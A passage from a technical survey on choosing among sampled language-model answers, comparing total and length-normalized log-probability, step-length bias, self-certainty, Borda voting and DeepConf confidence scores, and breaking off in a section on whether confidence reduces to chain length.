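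A milder form of the problem appears at ordinary beam sizes. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) plots BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, against beam size for an English–German model. BLEU peaks at a beam size of 10. Wider beams find more probable translations, but these are shorter than the human ones and score lower.

In 2021, Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho proposed the oversmoothing rate, which measures how widespread this fault is within a model. It is the share of positions in a correct translation where the model gives a higher probability to stopping than to the entire remaining text. Penalizing this rate during training made early end markers less probable. Wide beams then lowered quality less, though they still lowered it somewhat.

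The extreme case is rare in best-of-n selection, because the selector chooses only among answers that the model has sampled. Answers that are complete but too brief are more likely, such as those without written-out reasoning, which Huang and colleagues blamed for part of their losses at large n.

### Three corrections and what they assume

Write S for the total log-probability of an answer and m for its number of tokens. The three usual corrections are

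$$\text{average}=\frac{S}{m},\qquad \text{length penalty}=\frac{S}{\big((5+m)/6\big)^{\alpha}},\qquad \text{token bonus}=S+\beta m.$$

The length penalty comes from Google's 2016 translation system, and its constant α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the denominator is one and the score is simply the total. At α = 1 the score ranks answers by S/(m + 5), which is the average log-probability each answer would have if it contained five extra tokens of probability one. These extra tokens help a short answer more than a long one, so even at α = 1 the penalty favors short answers slightly more than plain averaging does. The token bonus adds a fixed amount β for every token, so a token raises the score if its probability is above $e^{-\beta}$ and lowers it if its probability is below that.

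A correction is fair only if good answers of every length get roughly the same score, and each formula achieves this under a different assumption about how totals fall with length. Averaging assumes that a good answer's total falls in proportion to its length, so that the thousandth token lowers it as much as the tenth. The length penalty with α below one assumes that the total falls more slowly, as it would if later tokens were easier to predict. The bonus assumes that the total falls by β with each token, after an initial drop that is the same for all answers.

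These assumptions are easier to defend in translation. The length of the source sentence is a good guide to the length of the translation, and developers can tune α or β on sentences that people have already translated. A language model may be asked a question that has both a one-word correct answer and a two-page one, so a single constant has to cover a much wider range of lengths.

The names of the scores can also be misleading. Africa and Mani describe one of their selection rules as using "cumulative log-probability", but the formula divides by the number of tokens, which they say is meant to reduce length bias. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check the formula.

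### An example that no setting gets right

The table compares three invented candidates. A is a cursory reply of five tokens, each with probability 0.5. B is a full answer of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.8. C starts with 40 tokens at 0.6 each, then repeats itself for 360 tokens at 0.99 each. A good selector would return B. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Candidate | Tokens | Total | Average | Length penalty, α = 0.4 | Length penalty, α = 0.6 |
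|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −3.47 | −0.69 | −2.83 | −2.55 |
| B | 50 | −11.16 | −0.22 | −4.60 | −2.95 |
| C | 400 | −24.05 | −0.06 | −4.46 | −1.92 |

The total picks A, and the average picks C. It would be natural to look for a value of α in between that picks B, but there isn't one. B beats A only if

$$\left(\frac{55}{10}\right)^{\alpha}>\frac{11.16}{3.47},$$

which requires α above 0.69. B beats C only if

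$$\left(\frac{405}{55}\right)^{\alpha}<\frac{24.05}{11.16},$$

which requires α below 0.38. As α increases, the winner switches directly from A to C at about 0.52. The token bonus fails in the same way. B needs a β above 0.17 to beat A and a β below 0.037 to beat C.

If C weren't among the candidates, length normalization would work as intended, and any α above 0.69 would correctly select B. It fails here because of C's loop, whose 360 tokens lower C's total by only 3.6 but raise its average from −0.51 to −0.06. Without the loop, C would lose to B on both measures. A formula that uses only the total and the length can't distinguish a long answer with consistently likely tokens from a mediocre one with a nearly certain tail.

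### Why the average isn't neutral

Averaging can favor longer answers even when none of them loops, because tokens tend to become more predictable as a text goes on. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, using Qwen-2.5-3B. They took 500 problems from each of three sets (school mathematics, science questions and mixed reasoning tasks), sampled 100 answers to each problem, and averaged the log-probabilities at each token position. After position 20, the average rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens.

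Suppose that token log-probabilities average −1.0 up to position 20 and then follow this trend. An answer that stops at 20 tokens has an average of −1.0, while one that continues to 60 tokens has an average of about −0.80. The longer answer wins even though the model gave its tokens no higher probability at any given position. The rise can't continue at this rate for long, since it would reach zero, or complete certainty, within another 70 tokens. Also, only long answers have late tokens, so if answers that grow long are more predictable throughout, part of the measured trend reflects which answers are still running at position 60 rather than the effect of position itself.

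Shi and colleagues describe the result as an unfair advantage for longer responses. Average log-probability can give longer responses this advantage, but total log-probability does not, because even a nearly certain token slightly lowers the total.

They found a similar pattern within sentences. Log-probability rose by about 0.08 for every five tokens after the punctuation mark that ended the previous sentence, which favors long sentences over short ones. The first tokens of an answer were also unusually probable, because many answers begin with stock phrases such as "To solve this problem". These phrases raise the average log-probability of short answers the most, because they make up a larger share of the tokens.

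Their correction multiplies the probability of the i-th token by

$$e^{-\beta_{\text{seq}}\,i}\;e^{-\beta_{\text{sent}}\,d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of tokens since the last sentence ended and the two constants set the strength of the correction. They also cap the result so that nearly certain tokens can't dominate. Leaving the cap aside, the first factor subtracts $\beta_{\text{seq}}(m+1)/2$ from the average log-probability of an m-token answer. It is therefore a penalty on length, applied to a score that had already been divided by length. To cancel a steady rise of 0.15 per ten tokens, $\beta_{\text{seq}}$ would have to be 0.015.

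With ten samples per question, the full correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 62.5%. Better selection probably accounts for only part of that gain, because Shi and colleagues tested the correction inside a method that steers generation toward varied answers, and the candidates improved too. The share of questions with at least one correct candidate rose from 67.9% to 68.8%.

Average log-probability can favor very short answers by chance, because an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. If the log-probabilities of single tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.8, their average has a standard deviation of 0.08 over 100 tokens and 0.4 over four. When a selector picks the highest average from many candidates, a four-token answer that happens to consist of nearly certain tokens can beat every longer one. The average can therefore favor either very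 short or very long answers, depending on which candidates are in the sample.

### Long steps and improbable first tokens

When a reasoning model's answer runs to thousands of tokens, its average log-probability also depends on how the model divides its reasoning into steps. Wang, Miao and colleagues discovered this while studying how developers choose training data (*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, 2026). To train a small model to reason, developers often collect solutions from larger models and keep those to which the small model gives the highest average log-probability. The idea is that the small model will learn most easily from text it was already likely to produce.

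Wang and colleagues had four large reasoning models write five solutions each to 800 mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, scored the 20 solutions to each problem, and they kept the five with the highest average scores. Nearly all the solutions were correct because a checker had already removed the others, so this selection could hardly favor correct solutions over incorrect ones. The selected solutions had noticeably longer steps, measured in tokens per sentence, than the rejected ones, whose steps were mostly short and averaged around 30 tokens. The result was the same when they split the text at blank lines or with a standard sentence splitter.

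Averaging favors long steps because the unlikely first token of a step has less effect on the average when more tokens follow it. At the start of a step, the model can continue a calculation, raise an objection or try something new, so no single token is very likely. In one example, a step of eight tokens begins "But again, only some cases are covered". Its average log-probability is −2.15, and its first token, at −6.69, lowers that average by 0.84. A step of 67 tokens also begins with "But again", but its average is −0.41, and its first token, at −5.48, lowers that average by only 0.08.

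The effect follows from how the average is built. If Z is the share of tokens that begin a step, then

$$\text{average}=Z\cdot(\text{average of first tokens})+(1-Z)\cdot(\text{average of all other tokens}).$$

Suppose that the first token of each step has an average log-probability of −3 and all other tokens average −0.3. A solution with ten-token steps then averages −0.57, and one with 60-token steps averages −0.35. The second solution scores higher only because it starts new steps less often. First tokens explain only part of the gap in the published example, where the two steps would still average about −1.5 and −0.3 without them.

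Solution length and step length had opposite effects in this experiment. Among solutions from the same source model, longer ones had higher averages, as the position effect would suggest. But the selected solutions were shorter than the rejected ones, at about 9,800 tokens compared with 15,400. One of the four source models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote in longer steps and had much higher averages than the others, so most of the selected solutions came from it. Selection therefore depended largely on which model wrote a solution instead of on the solution's quality.

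Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. The first leaves out the first token of every step when computing the average. The second keeps it but fits a linear regression to estimate how much the average depends on Z, and then subtracts that part:

$$\text{corrected score}=\text{average}-\gamma Z .$$

For all solutions together, the fitted γ was −0.68, so the correction adds 0.068 to a solution with ten-token steps and 0.011 to one with 60-token steps. But γ isn't very stable. When Wang and colleagues added total length to the regression, γ for the solutions by Qwen3-32B went from −0.53 to −0.04, although length itself received almost no weight. Based on the formula for the average, a simpler way to remove the effect would be to give first tokens the same fixed weight in every solution.

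Models were trained on the selected solutions to test whether the corrections helped. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on two mathematics tests after training on solutions chosen by each rule.

| Rule for choosing solutions | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log-probability | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Random choice | 24.2% | 73.2% |
| Shortest solutions | 20.8% | 71.2% |
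| Longest solutions | 26.7% | 77.8% |
| Highest average without first tokens | 28.3% | 77.8% |
| Highest regression-corrected score | 30.8% | 80.0% |
| Lowest regression-corrected score | 28.3% | 77.4% |

Choosing the solution with the highest average log-probability was the worst rule, performing well below random choice. Both corrections fixed this, but it's less clear that the corrected score measures quality, because even the solutions with the lowest corrected scores made better training data than a random selection. Wang and colleagues note that their rules draw more evenly on the four source models, which may explain much of the gain.

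The experiment also differs from best-of-n, where all candidates come from one model and probably have more similar step lengths, and where the goal is a correct answer, not useful training data. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the bias is as strong when a model scores its own samples. The mechanism should still be present, because the formula holds for any text and longer steps had higher averages within each of the four source models.

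### Does the choice change accuracy?

In the largest direct comparison covered here, from *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, the choice between total and average likelihood made little difference to best-of-n accuracy, despite the many ways either can go wrong. Five open models with three to nine billion parameters generated up to 40 answers per question at temperature 1. The figures below are accuracies with 40 candidates, averaged over the five models.

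| Benchmark | Total | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (short science answers) | 62.3% | 59.7% | 67.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 20.5% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Arithmetic | 76.3% | 76.2% | 97.2% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 71.3% | 71.0% | 92.1% |
| Formal logic | 38.2% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| Mean | 53.7% | 53.0% | 66.0% |

The small difference between total and average comes almost entirely from one model, Gemma2-9B, on the two science sets. On SciQ, the total reached 74.2% with this model and the average 62.2%. The gap widened as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 40, with the total gaining five points and the average losing four. Without these two results, both rules have a mean of 54.0%.

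The way the test marked science answers may have contributed to that gap. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was above 0.3. This score falls as an answer gets longer. If the reference is one word, an answer that contains it passes only if it has five words or fewer. Some of Gemma's answers continued after the solution, with remarks such as "Let me verify". This marking scheme therefore gives an advantage to a rule that favors short answers, whether or not the rule is better at finding correct ones.

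For the two Qwen2.5 models, selecting by total and selecting by average gave scores within 0.8 points of each other on every benchmark, so the two rules were probably returning the same candidate most of the time. A very short answer made of nearly certain tokens would rank first under both. The prompts for the mathematics and logic questions specified the format of the final answer, so a reply with just a number in that format and no working could be such a candidate. The paper doesn't report how long the selected answers were, so this explanation is a guess, but it would fit the poor results. On arithmetic, the smaller Qwen model reached 89% with greedy decoding and only 45% when selecting among 40 samples by total.

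Majority vote beat the total in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average in 23. Most of the exceptions were on GPQA, where answers vary in wording and voting is less effective.

The size of the vote's lead is uncertain because every method had to choose from all the samples, including empty and degenerate ones, and the paper doesn't report how many were unusable. On the longer tasks, the model also had to finish within 512 tokens. Unusable samples are likely to hurt probability scores more than a vote. A rule that returns the highest-scoring sample fails if a single empty or broken one scores highest, whereas unusable samples change the result of a vote only if they outnumber the samples for each real answer.

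The majority-vote results suggest that at least some of the tests included many unusable samples. On GSM8K, the smaller Qwen model's majority-vote accuracy was 65% with 5 samples, 53% with 10, 88% with 20 and 90% with 40. Each of the other four models was also less accurate with 10 samples than with 5. A vote should become more reliable with more samples of the same kind, but the experiment drew a new set for each sample count, and the sets of 10 may have contained a higher proportion of unusable samples.

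Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the average generally gave larger gains than the total. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the better rule depends on which faulty candidates are in the sample. Dividing by length helps when they are mostly short answers that skip the reasoning, hurts when they are long and padded, and makes little difference when they are short and nearly certain.

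## Self-certainty and other scores built on the whole token distribution

Total and average log-probability ignore the probabilities of the tokens that weren't chosen, which can also be informative. Suppose two candidates each contain a token with probability 0.5. In one, a single rival token has almost all of the remaining probability, while in the other, thousands of tokens share it. Both tokens add the same amount to the log-probability, although the model's distribution was much more concentrated in the first case. Scores built on the whole token distribution are meant to capture this difference.

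### Entropy, Gini concentration and self-certainty

Kang and colleagues compared several scores that work in two stages. A formula first turns each next-token distribution into a number that is meant to be higher when the model is surer. The program then averages these numbers over the answer's tokens. Write V for the size of the vocabulary and $p_j$ for the probability of the j-th token in it. For a single step, the three main formulas are

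$$\text{negative entropy}=\sum_{j}p_j\log p_j,\qquad \text{Gini concentration}=\sum_{j}p_j^2,\qquad \text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j}\log(V p_j).$$

Negative entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and −log V when every token is equally likely. Gini concentration is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token, so it ranges from 1/V to 1. Kang and colleagues also tried the negative of e raised to the entropy. This score ranks single steps exactly as negative entropy does, but averaging it over an answer gives more weight to the least certain steps.

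Self-certainty is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, in which every token has probability 1/V, to the model's distribution. It is zero when the model's distribution is uniform. It has no upper limit because it keeps growing as any token's probability approaches zero.

Self-certainty uses the divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's, and the direction matters. The reverse divergence, from the model's distribution to the uniform one, equals log V minus the entropy, so it would rank candidates exactly as negative entropy does. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's own probability, so tokens with very low probability hardly count. Self-certainty weights all the log-probabilities equally, including those of very unlikely tokens.

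What each step adds to any of these scores doesn't depend on which token the program picks at that step. Picking an unlikely token lowers an answer's log-probability directly, but it affects these scores only by changing the context for later steps.

### A calculation with four tokens

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and the distribution P = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The program computes self-certainty for this step as follows:

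1. Multiply each probability by the vocabulary size, four. This gives 3.88, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04.
2. Take the logarithms, which are 1.36, −3.22, −3.22 and −3.22.
3. Average them over the vocabulary. The result is −2.08.
4. Change the sign, so that the self-certainty is 2.08.

Now take Q = (0.70, 0.299, 0.0005, 0.0005). The four logarithms are 1.03, 0.18, −6.21 and −6.21, and the self-certainty is 2.81.

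| Score | P | Q | Surer distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (lower is surer) | 0.17 | 0.62 | P |
| Gini concentration | 0.94 | 0.58 | P |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 2.81 | Q |

Self-certainty is higher for Q than for P because Q's two unlikely tokens are 20 times less probable than P's three. Most people would call P more certain, since it has one clearly most likely token while Q has two likely tokens. The difference in scores follows from the formula and isn't an experimental finding, but the effect gets stronger as the vocabulary grows.

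Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the top two have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 while the rest share the remaining 0.01 equally. If the top two change to 0.495 each, the model goes from near certainty about one token to an even split between two. Entropy rises from 0.23 to 0.86, but self-certainty falls by only about 0.00003, because it weights all 100,000 tokens equally and only two have changed. If the top two instead barely change and the combined probability of the others halves to 0.005, self-certainty rises by 0.69.

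Self-certainty can still rise with confidence in the ordinary sense. If the top token's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.97 and all the others shrink in proportion, self-certainty rises by 2.8. Whether it works as a measure of confidence therefore depends on how real models distribute probability among unlikely tokens.

Kang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for their choice, based on how training changes the score. The derivative of self-certainty with respect to the logit of token k is $p_k-1/V$. A small training step that makes a target token y more probable changes each logit in proportion to $\delta_{ky}-p_k$, where $\delta_{ky}$ is one for the target and zero for every other token. Multiplying the two and adding over the vocabulary gives

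$$\sum_{k}\Big(p_k-\frac1V\Big)\big(\delta_{ky}-p_k\big)=p_y-\sum_k p_k^2 .$$

Self-certainty therefore rises if the target's probability is above the Gini concentration and falls if it is below. In Q, the Gini concentration is 0.58, so training on the first token (0.70) would raise self-certainty and training on the second (0.299) would lower it. Training on the most probable token always raises self-certainty unless that token already has all the probability.

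The result suggests that self-certainty should be high where the model has already learned from training what to predict. High self-certainty therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can learn a common mistake just as thoroughly. Researchers have also used self-certainty as a training reward because of this link to training.

### How well self-certainty picks answers

Kang and colleagues ran most of their tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled up to 64 responses per question at temperature 0.6 and gave every selector the same samples. For the first comparison they used LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems released after the model, which is therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in training. With 16 or more candidates, the token-distribution scores generally beat perplexity. Self-certainty was the only one whose accuracy kept rising at 32 and 64 candidates.

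The table gives their results on four sets of questions, with 32 candidates for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the others. MATH contains competition-style problems harder than GSM8K's, and CRUXEval-O asks for the output of short Python programs. The first row gives the results of taking the first response that contains a readable answer, which is close to taking a single random sample.

| Rule | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
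|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 17.66% | 82.08% | 49.09% | 42.93% |
| Lowest perplexity | 18.32% | 87.81% | 51.96% | 45.10% |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.01% | 88.90% | 56.70% | 45.83% |
| Majority vote | 26.25% | 90.99% | 63.40% | 50.42% |

On all four sets, self-certainty was more accurate than perplexity but less accurate than majority vote. On MATH, it gained 7.6 points over the first readable answer, about half of majority vote's gain. Going from 8 to 64 candidates on MATH raised self-certainty's accuracy from 54.63% to 56.70%, while perplexity's fell from 53.34% to 51.96%.

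Self-certainty also did clearly worse than majority vote with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On the MATH problems of medium difficulty, going from 4 candidates to 64 raised accuracy from 83.29% to 84.08% with self-certainty and from 83.64% to 87.62% with majority vote. These results come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

Self-certainty is more useful for tasks where voting is impossible, such as writing programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, choosing the most self-certain of 64 samples raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 18.14% for a single sample to 21.90%. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a larger model specialized in code, from 52.12% to 55.43%. Kang and colleagues also tried universal self-consistency, which prompts the model to pick the response most consistent with the others. With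 eight samples, this method was slightly less accurate than greedy decoding on the Llama model and within 0.3 percentage points of self-certainty on the Qwen model.

A process reward model, which scores every step of a solution, beat self-certainty on both GSM8K (95.15% against 88.90%) and CRUXEval-O (48.61% against 45.83%). An outcome reward model, which scores only the complete response, was about one point better than self-certainty on GSM8K but reached only 39.62% on CRUXEval-O, which is worse than taking the first readable answer. The process reward model has seven billion parameters and was built for mathematics. A developer who already has a suitable reward model would have little reason to prefer self-certainty on these tasks.

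### Responses without an answer

Some of Llama's responses to the MATH problems contained no answer that a program could extract. Kang and colleagues attribute this mostly to repetition, early stopping and long chains of reasoning that never follow the format instructions. These responses scored well on perplexity, consistent with the likelihood trap, but poorly on self-certainty. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones.

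This evidence comes from a histogram of responses to all the MATH problems at the second-highest difficulty level, so it pools different questions, as Huang and colleagues' comparison of log-probabilities did. In the paper with the histogram, average self-certainty fell as problems got harder, for both correct and incorrect responses, and less than 2% of responses to the easiest problems lacked an answer. Some of the separation in the histogram could therefore reflect hard questions instead of bad responses, even within one difficulty level. The histogram also groups loops with early stops and runaway chains, so it can't show whether self-certainty penalizes each of them.

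Kang and colleagues report that loops get low self-certainty scores, but they don't test why. The reason isn't obvious from the formula, because the tokens in a loop have probabilities near 1 and leave little for all the others, which would normally raise self-certainty.

Before comparing the selectors' accuracy, they removed every response without an extractable answer. This simplified the comparison with majority vote, which can't count such responses, but it means the accuracies in the table don't measure how well self-certainty avoids them. It also kept perplexity from selecting the ones it scored too highly, so perplexity's disadvantage in ordinary use may be larger than the table suggests.

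The filter also complicates the comparison with greedy decoding, which produces only one response and can't replace it if it lacks an answer. On LiveBench-Math, greedy decoding scored 12.23% and self-certainty 22.01%. Taking the first readable answer scored 17.66%, so more than half of the apparent gain from self-certainty may come from discarding unreadable responses.

### Early mistakes and later confidence

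Kang and colleagues argue that averaging over the whole answer works because a mistake lowers the model's confidence in everything that follows. In their example, a problem leads to the equation x² − 12x + 16 = 0. One continuation wrongly factors the left side as (x − 4)(x − 4), and the other applies the quadratic formula. The wrong continuation had an average self-certainty of 14.49, and the correct one 17.02. But the wrong one also had a slightly better (lower) perplexity, 1.18 against 1.21.

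The two continuations already differed in self-certainty after the first token, at 14.85 and 17.53. They can differ this early because the published formula scores each token by the distribution that the model computes after reading it. Kang and colleagues conclude that token-distribution scores can be used to recognize correct reasoning from its first few tokens. A single chosen example can't support this general claim, and later results from reasoning models are evidence against it.

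They also replaced the uniform reference distribution with the frequencies of tokens in Llama's own solutions to MATH training problems, which gives common tokens more weight and rare ones almost none. With 64 candidates, accuracy on MATH hardly changed, going from 56.46% to 56.78% in a single run. On GSM8K it fell from 88.55% to 86.35%. Weighting every token equally was therefore not essential on MATH, but it worked better on GSM8K, whose questions differ from those that supplied the frequencies.

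### Does self-certainty depend on length?

Kang and colleagues plotted each score against response length for the LiveBench-Math samples. The other scores, including negative entropy and Gini concentration, all tended to rise with length, but self-certainty did not. They concluded that length doesn't bias self-certainty as a measure of quality and that a model can't inflate it by adding meaningless reasoning.

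The plot supports a much narrower conclusion. It covers one model and one set of problems, measures length in characters, and has no correlation coefficient. Nobody tested whether adding meaningless text to the responses would change their scores.

Pooling responses to different questions can also hide a dependence on length. Suppose two responses to an easy question have 500 and 1,000 characters, with self-certainty scores of 17.4 and 17.8, and two responses to a hard question have 1,500 and 2,000 characters, with scores of 17.2 and 17.6. For each question the longer response scores 0.4 higher, so a selector would pick it both times, but across all four responses the correlation between length and score is zero. These numbers are invented, but the conditions for such a pattern seem plausible, since self-certainty falls with difficulty and harder problems often need longer solutions.

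### Spuriously confident answers and Borda voting

One way to combine confidence with voting is to group the candidates by final answer, average the self-certainty in each group, and return the answer with the highest average. On MATH, this rule scored 46.92% with 8 candidates and 32.94% with 64, both below the 49% from taking the first readable answer.

This probably happens because the average score for a rare answer is less stable. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 around a mean of 17.2 for correct candidates and 17.0 for incorrect ones. If 30 candidates share the correct answer, their average will be close to 17.2. If 20 others each have a different wrong answer, each forms a group of one, and the highest of their 20 scores will typically be about 17.9. Drawing more samples adds more of these single-candidate groups, and so more chances of a spuriously high score.

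Choosing the single most self-certain candidate is less vulnerable, because any of the 30 correct candidates could also score high, and the best of them would typically reach about 18.2. This fits the results on MATH, where accuracy improved with more samples under that rule but collapsed when self-certainty was averaged over candidates with the same answer. The collapse shows that wrong answers with high self-certainty are common enough to matter, but it exaggerates how much they hurt ordinary best-of-n.

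Summing the scores in each group instead of averaging them gave 63.51% with 64 candidates, almost the same as the plain vote's 63.40%. In the published examples, most responses have a self-certainty between about 14 and 18, so each one adds a similar amount and the sum is nearly a count of votes.

Kang and colleagues wanted a method that uses the order of the scores but not their size, and they based it on the Borda count, an election method in which higher-ranked candidates get more points. The program ranks the n responses by self-certainty. The response with rank r then casts

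$$v(r)=(n-r+1)^{p}$$

votes for its final answer, and the answer with the most votes wins. At p = 0 every response has one vote, which is plain majority voting. As p grows, the top-ranked response gains more influence until it decides the result alone.

The paper illustrates the method with a problem about the price of 16 glasses, whose correct answer is $64. Six responses, ordered from highest to lowest self-certainty, gave the answers 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. The top response mistakenly treated the prices as a geometric series. Choosing by self-certainty alone gives 12.5, and a majority vote gives 50. With p = 1, the responses get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes in that order, so 64 wins with nine votes, and the two wrong answers get six each.

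In this example, 64 wins only if p is between about 0.5 and 2.5. Below that range 50 wins, and above it 12.5 does. As a rule of thumb, Kang and colleagues suggest p = 0.3 for up to 16 samples, which would pick 50, the wrong answer here. They prefer to tune p on a few hundred questions from the same task.

On MATH with 64 candidates, Borda voting with p = 1.2 reached 64.10%, compared with 63.40% for the plain vote. The same setting gained about 0.4 points on each of LiveBench-Math and CRUXEval-O and lost 0.04 points on GSM8K. At p = 2, accuracy on MATH fell to 60.02%. The gains over a plain vote are small, and the best p in each column is picked on the same questions used to report accuracy, so a developer should expect slightly lower accuracy than those best results on new questions.

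Self-certainty may not be essential to the gains either. On the hardest MATH problems, the plain vote scored 37.99%. Borda voting scored 39.43% with self-certainty, 39.35% with Gini concentration and 39.12% with entropy, each at the better of two values of p. The difference between self-certainty and Gini concentration is about one problem, in a single run.

### DeepConf: confidence in part of a chain

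Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, adapted these ideas to reasoning models, whose chains of working can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Their method, DeepConf, starts from a token confidence that uses only the k most probable tokens at each step:

$$C_i=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j).$$

Here $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the j-th most probable token at step i. If k covers the whole vocabulary, the score equals self-certainty plus the constant log V, so the two rank candidates identically. With a small k, the program stores fewer numbers, and the thousands of very unlikely tokens no longer affect the score.

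This can change which distribution gets the higher confidence score. For the four-token distributions P and Q, k = 2 gives confidences of 2.32 and 0.78, so P ranks ahead. With k = 3 they are almost equal, at 3.08 and 3.05, and with k = 4 Q leads again. With k = 1 the score would rise as the top token became less probable. Fu and colleagues call the average token confidence over a chain self-certainty, but with a small k this average can rank candidates differently from the original self-certainty score.

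They object to averaging over a whole chain because a few confident passages can hide a stretch where the reasoning broke down. This is the reverse of Kang and colleagues' argument that one early mistake lowers confidence from then on. DeepConf therefore includes several scores for parts of a chain:

- Lowest group confidence is the lowest average token confidence in any sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens.
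- Bottom-10% group confidence is the mean over the tenth of all windows with the lowest averages.
- Tail confidence is the average over the end of the chain, either its last 2,048 tokens or its last 10%.

Three invented chains of six tokens show how these rules differ. The window and the tail are each two tokens long.

| Chain | Token confidences | Mean | Lowest group | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
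| A | 12, 12, 4, 4, 12, 12 | 9.3 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 12, 12, 12, 12, 5, 5 | 9.7 | 5 | 5 |

The mean ranks C first, lowest group confidence ranks B first, and tail confidence ranks A first.

DeepConf holds a vote among the highest-scoring chains instead of returning the single best one. It keeps a set share of them, usually the top 10% or the top 90%, and weights each chain's vote for its final answer in proportion to the chain's confidence. Fu and colleagues tested this on five open reasoning models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, using questions from four mathematics competitions and the science set GPQA. For each question they generated 4,096 chains, drew 512 at random for each vote, and repeated the draw 64 times.

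The table shows average accuracy over 23 combinations of model and question set. A plain majority vote averaged 83.0%.

| Confidence score | Weighted vote, all chains | Weighted vote, top 10% of chains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the chain | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Lowest group confidence | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Tail, last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| First 10% of the chain | 83.0% | 81.9% |

Weighting the votes had almost no effect by itself, much like adding up self-certainty scores on MATH. The improvement came from discarding 90% of the chains. Scores for parts of a chain did about half a point better than the mean. Filtering by confidence in the first 10% of the chain made the vote worse, which is evidence against the idea that the first few tokens show whether the reasoning is correct. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that chains begin by restating the problem and planning.

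These averages combine large gains and losses. On the four mathematics competitions, keeping the 10% of sampled answers that scored highest on lowest group confidence beat a plain vote in 12 of 20 combinations of model and competition, by up to 9.4 points, and did worse in the other eight, by up to 4.7 points. Across all 20 combinations, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on average. Keeping the top 90% changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

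Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions where the model's most confident chains agree on a wrong answer. Selecting by mean confidence is especially prone to this. When they kept the 10% of chains with the highest mean confidence from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 80.3%. When they ranked chains by lowest group confidence instead, accuracy was still 92.0%.

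Each of these competitions has only 30 problems, so one problem counts for 3.3 percentage points. The most prominent result, a rise from 97.0% to 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 with tail confidence, amounts to less than one problem. Repeating the draw 64 times reduces the noise from sampling chains, but it can't show how the method would do on other problems. Fu and colleagues also didn't separate the effect of confidence from that of chain length, an issue other researchers have since audited.

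Lowest group confidence can also save computation. Once any window falls below a threshold, the chain's final score must also be below it, so the program can stop generating that chain. DeepConf sets the threshold for each question from 16 complete chains. It also stops generating new chains when one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote.

For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, abandoning low-confidence chains used 30% fewer tokens than running 512 full chains. Adding the rule about agreement raised the saving to 67%, so that rule accounted for more than half of the total. For DeepSeek-8B, abandoning chains alone saved 57%, and both rules together saved 78%. Accuracy rose by 4.7 and 5.8 points respectively. The token savings strengthen the case for DeepConf beyond the accuracy results, since a method that only matched a plain vote would still be worth using if it needed half the tokens.

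A different research group found small and uneven benefits. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested self-certainty and DeepConf on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with eight samples per question. On GSM8K, a plain vote at temperature 1 scored 31.61%, self-certainty 32.22% and DeepConf 33.36%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the scores were 16.24%, 14.68% and 16.76%. Lowering the temperature of the plain vote to 0.6 improved accuracy more than either confidence method did, to 41.32% on GSM8K and 17.84% on MMLU-Pro.

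## How much of a confidence score is answer length

When a reasoning model samples several chains for one problem, the wrong chains tend to be longer than the correct ones. A score that falls as chains get longer will therefore rank correct chains higher fairly often, even if it measures only length. Ranking chains by length requires no probabilities, so a confidence score is worth computing only if it adds information beyond length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tests whether DeepConf's main score does.

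### Separating confidence from length

Mallappa uses the within-problem AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random incorrect one for the same problem. This avoids pooling answers to different problems, which would mix in differences in difficulty. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The calculation can use only mixed problems, which have at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

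Length gets the same treatment as any other score, with the shortest chain ranked first. To find out whether a confidence score contains anything more, Mallappa subtracts the part that length predicts. If chain i of problem p has score $s_{pi}$ and log length $\ell_{pi}$, what remains is

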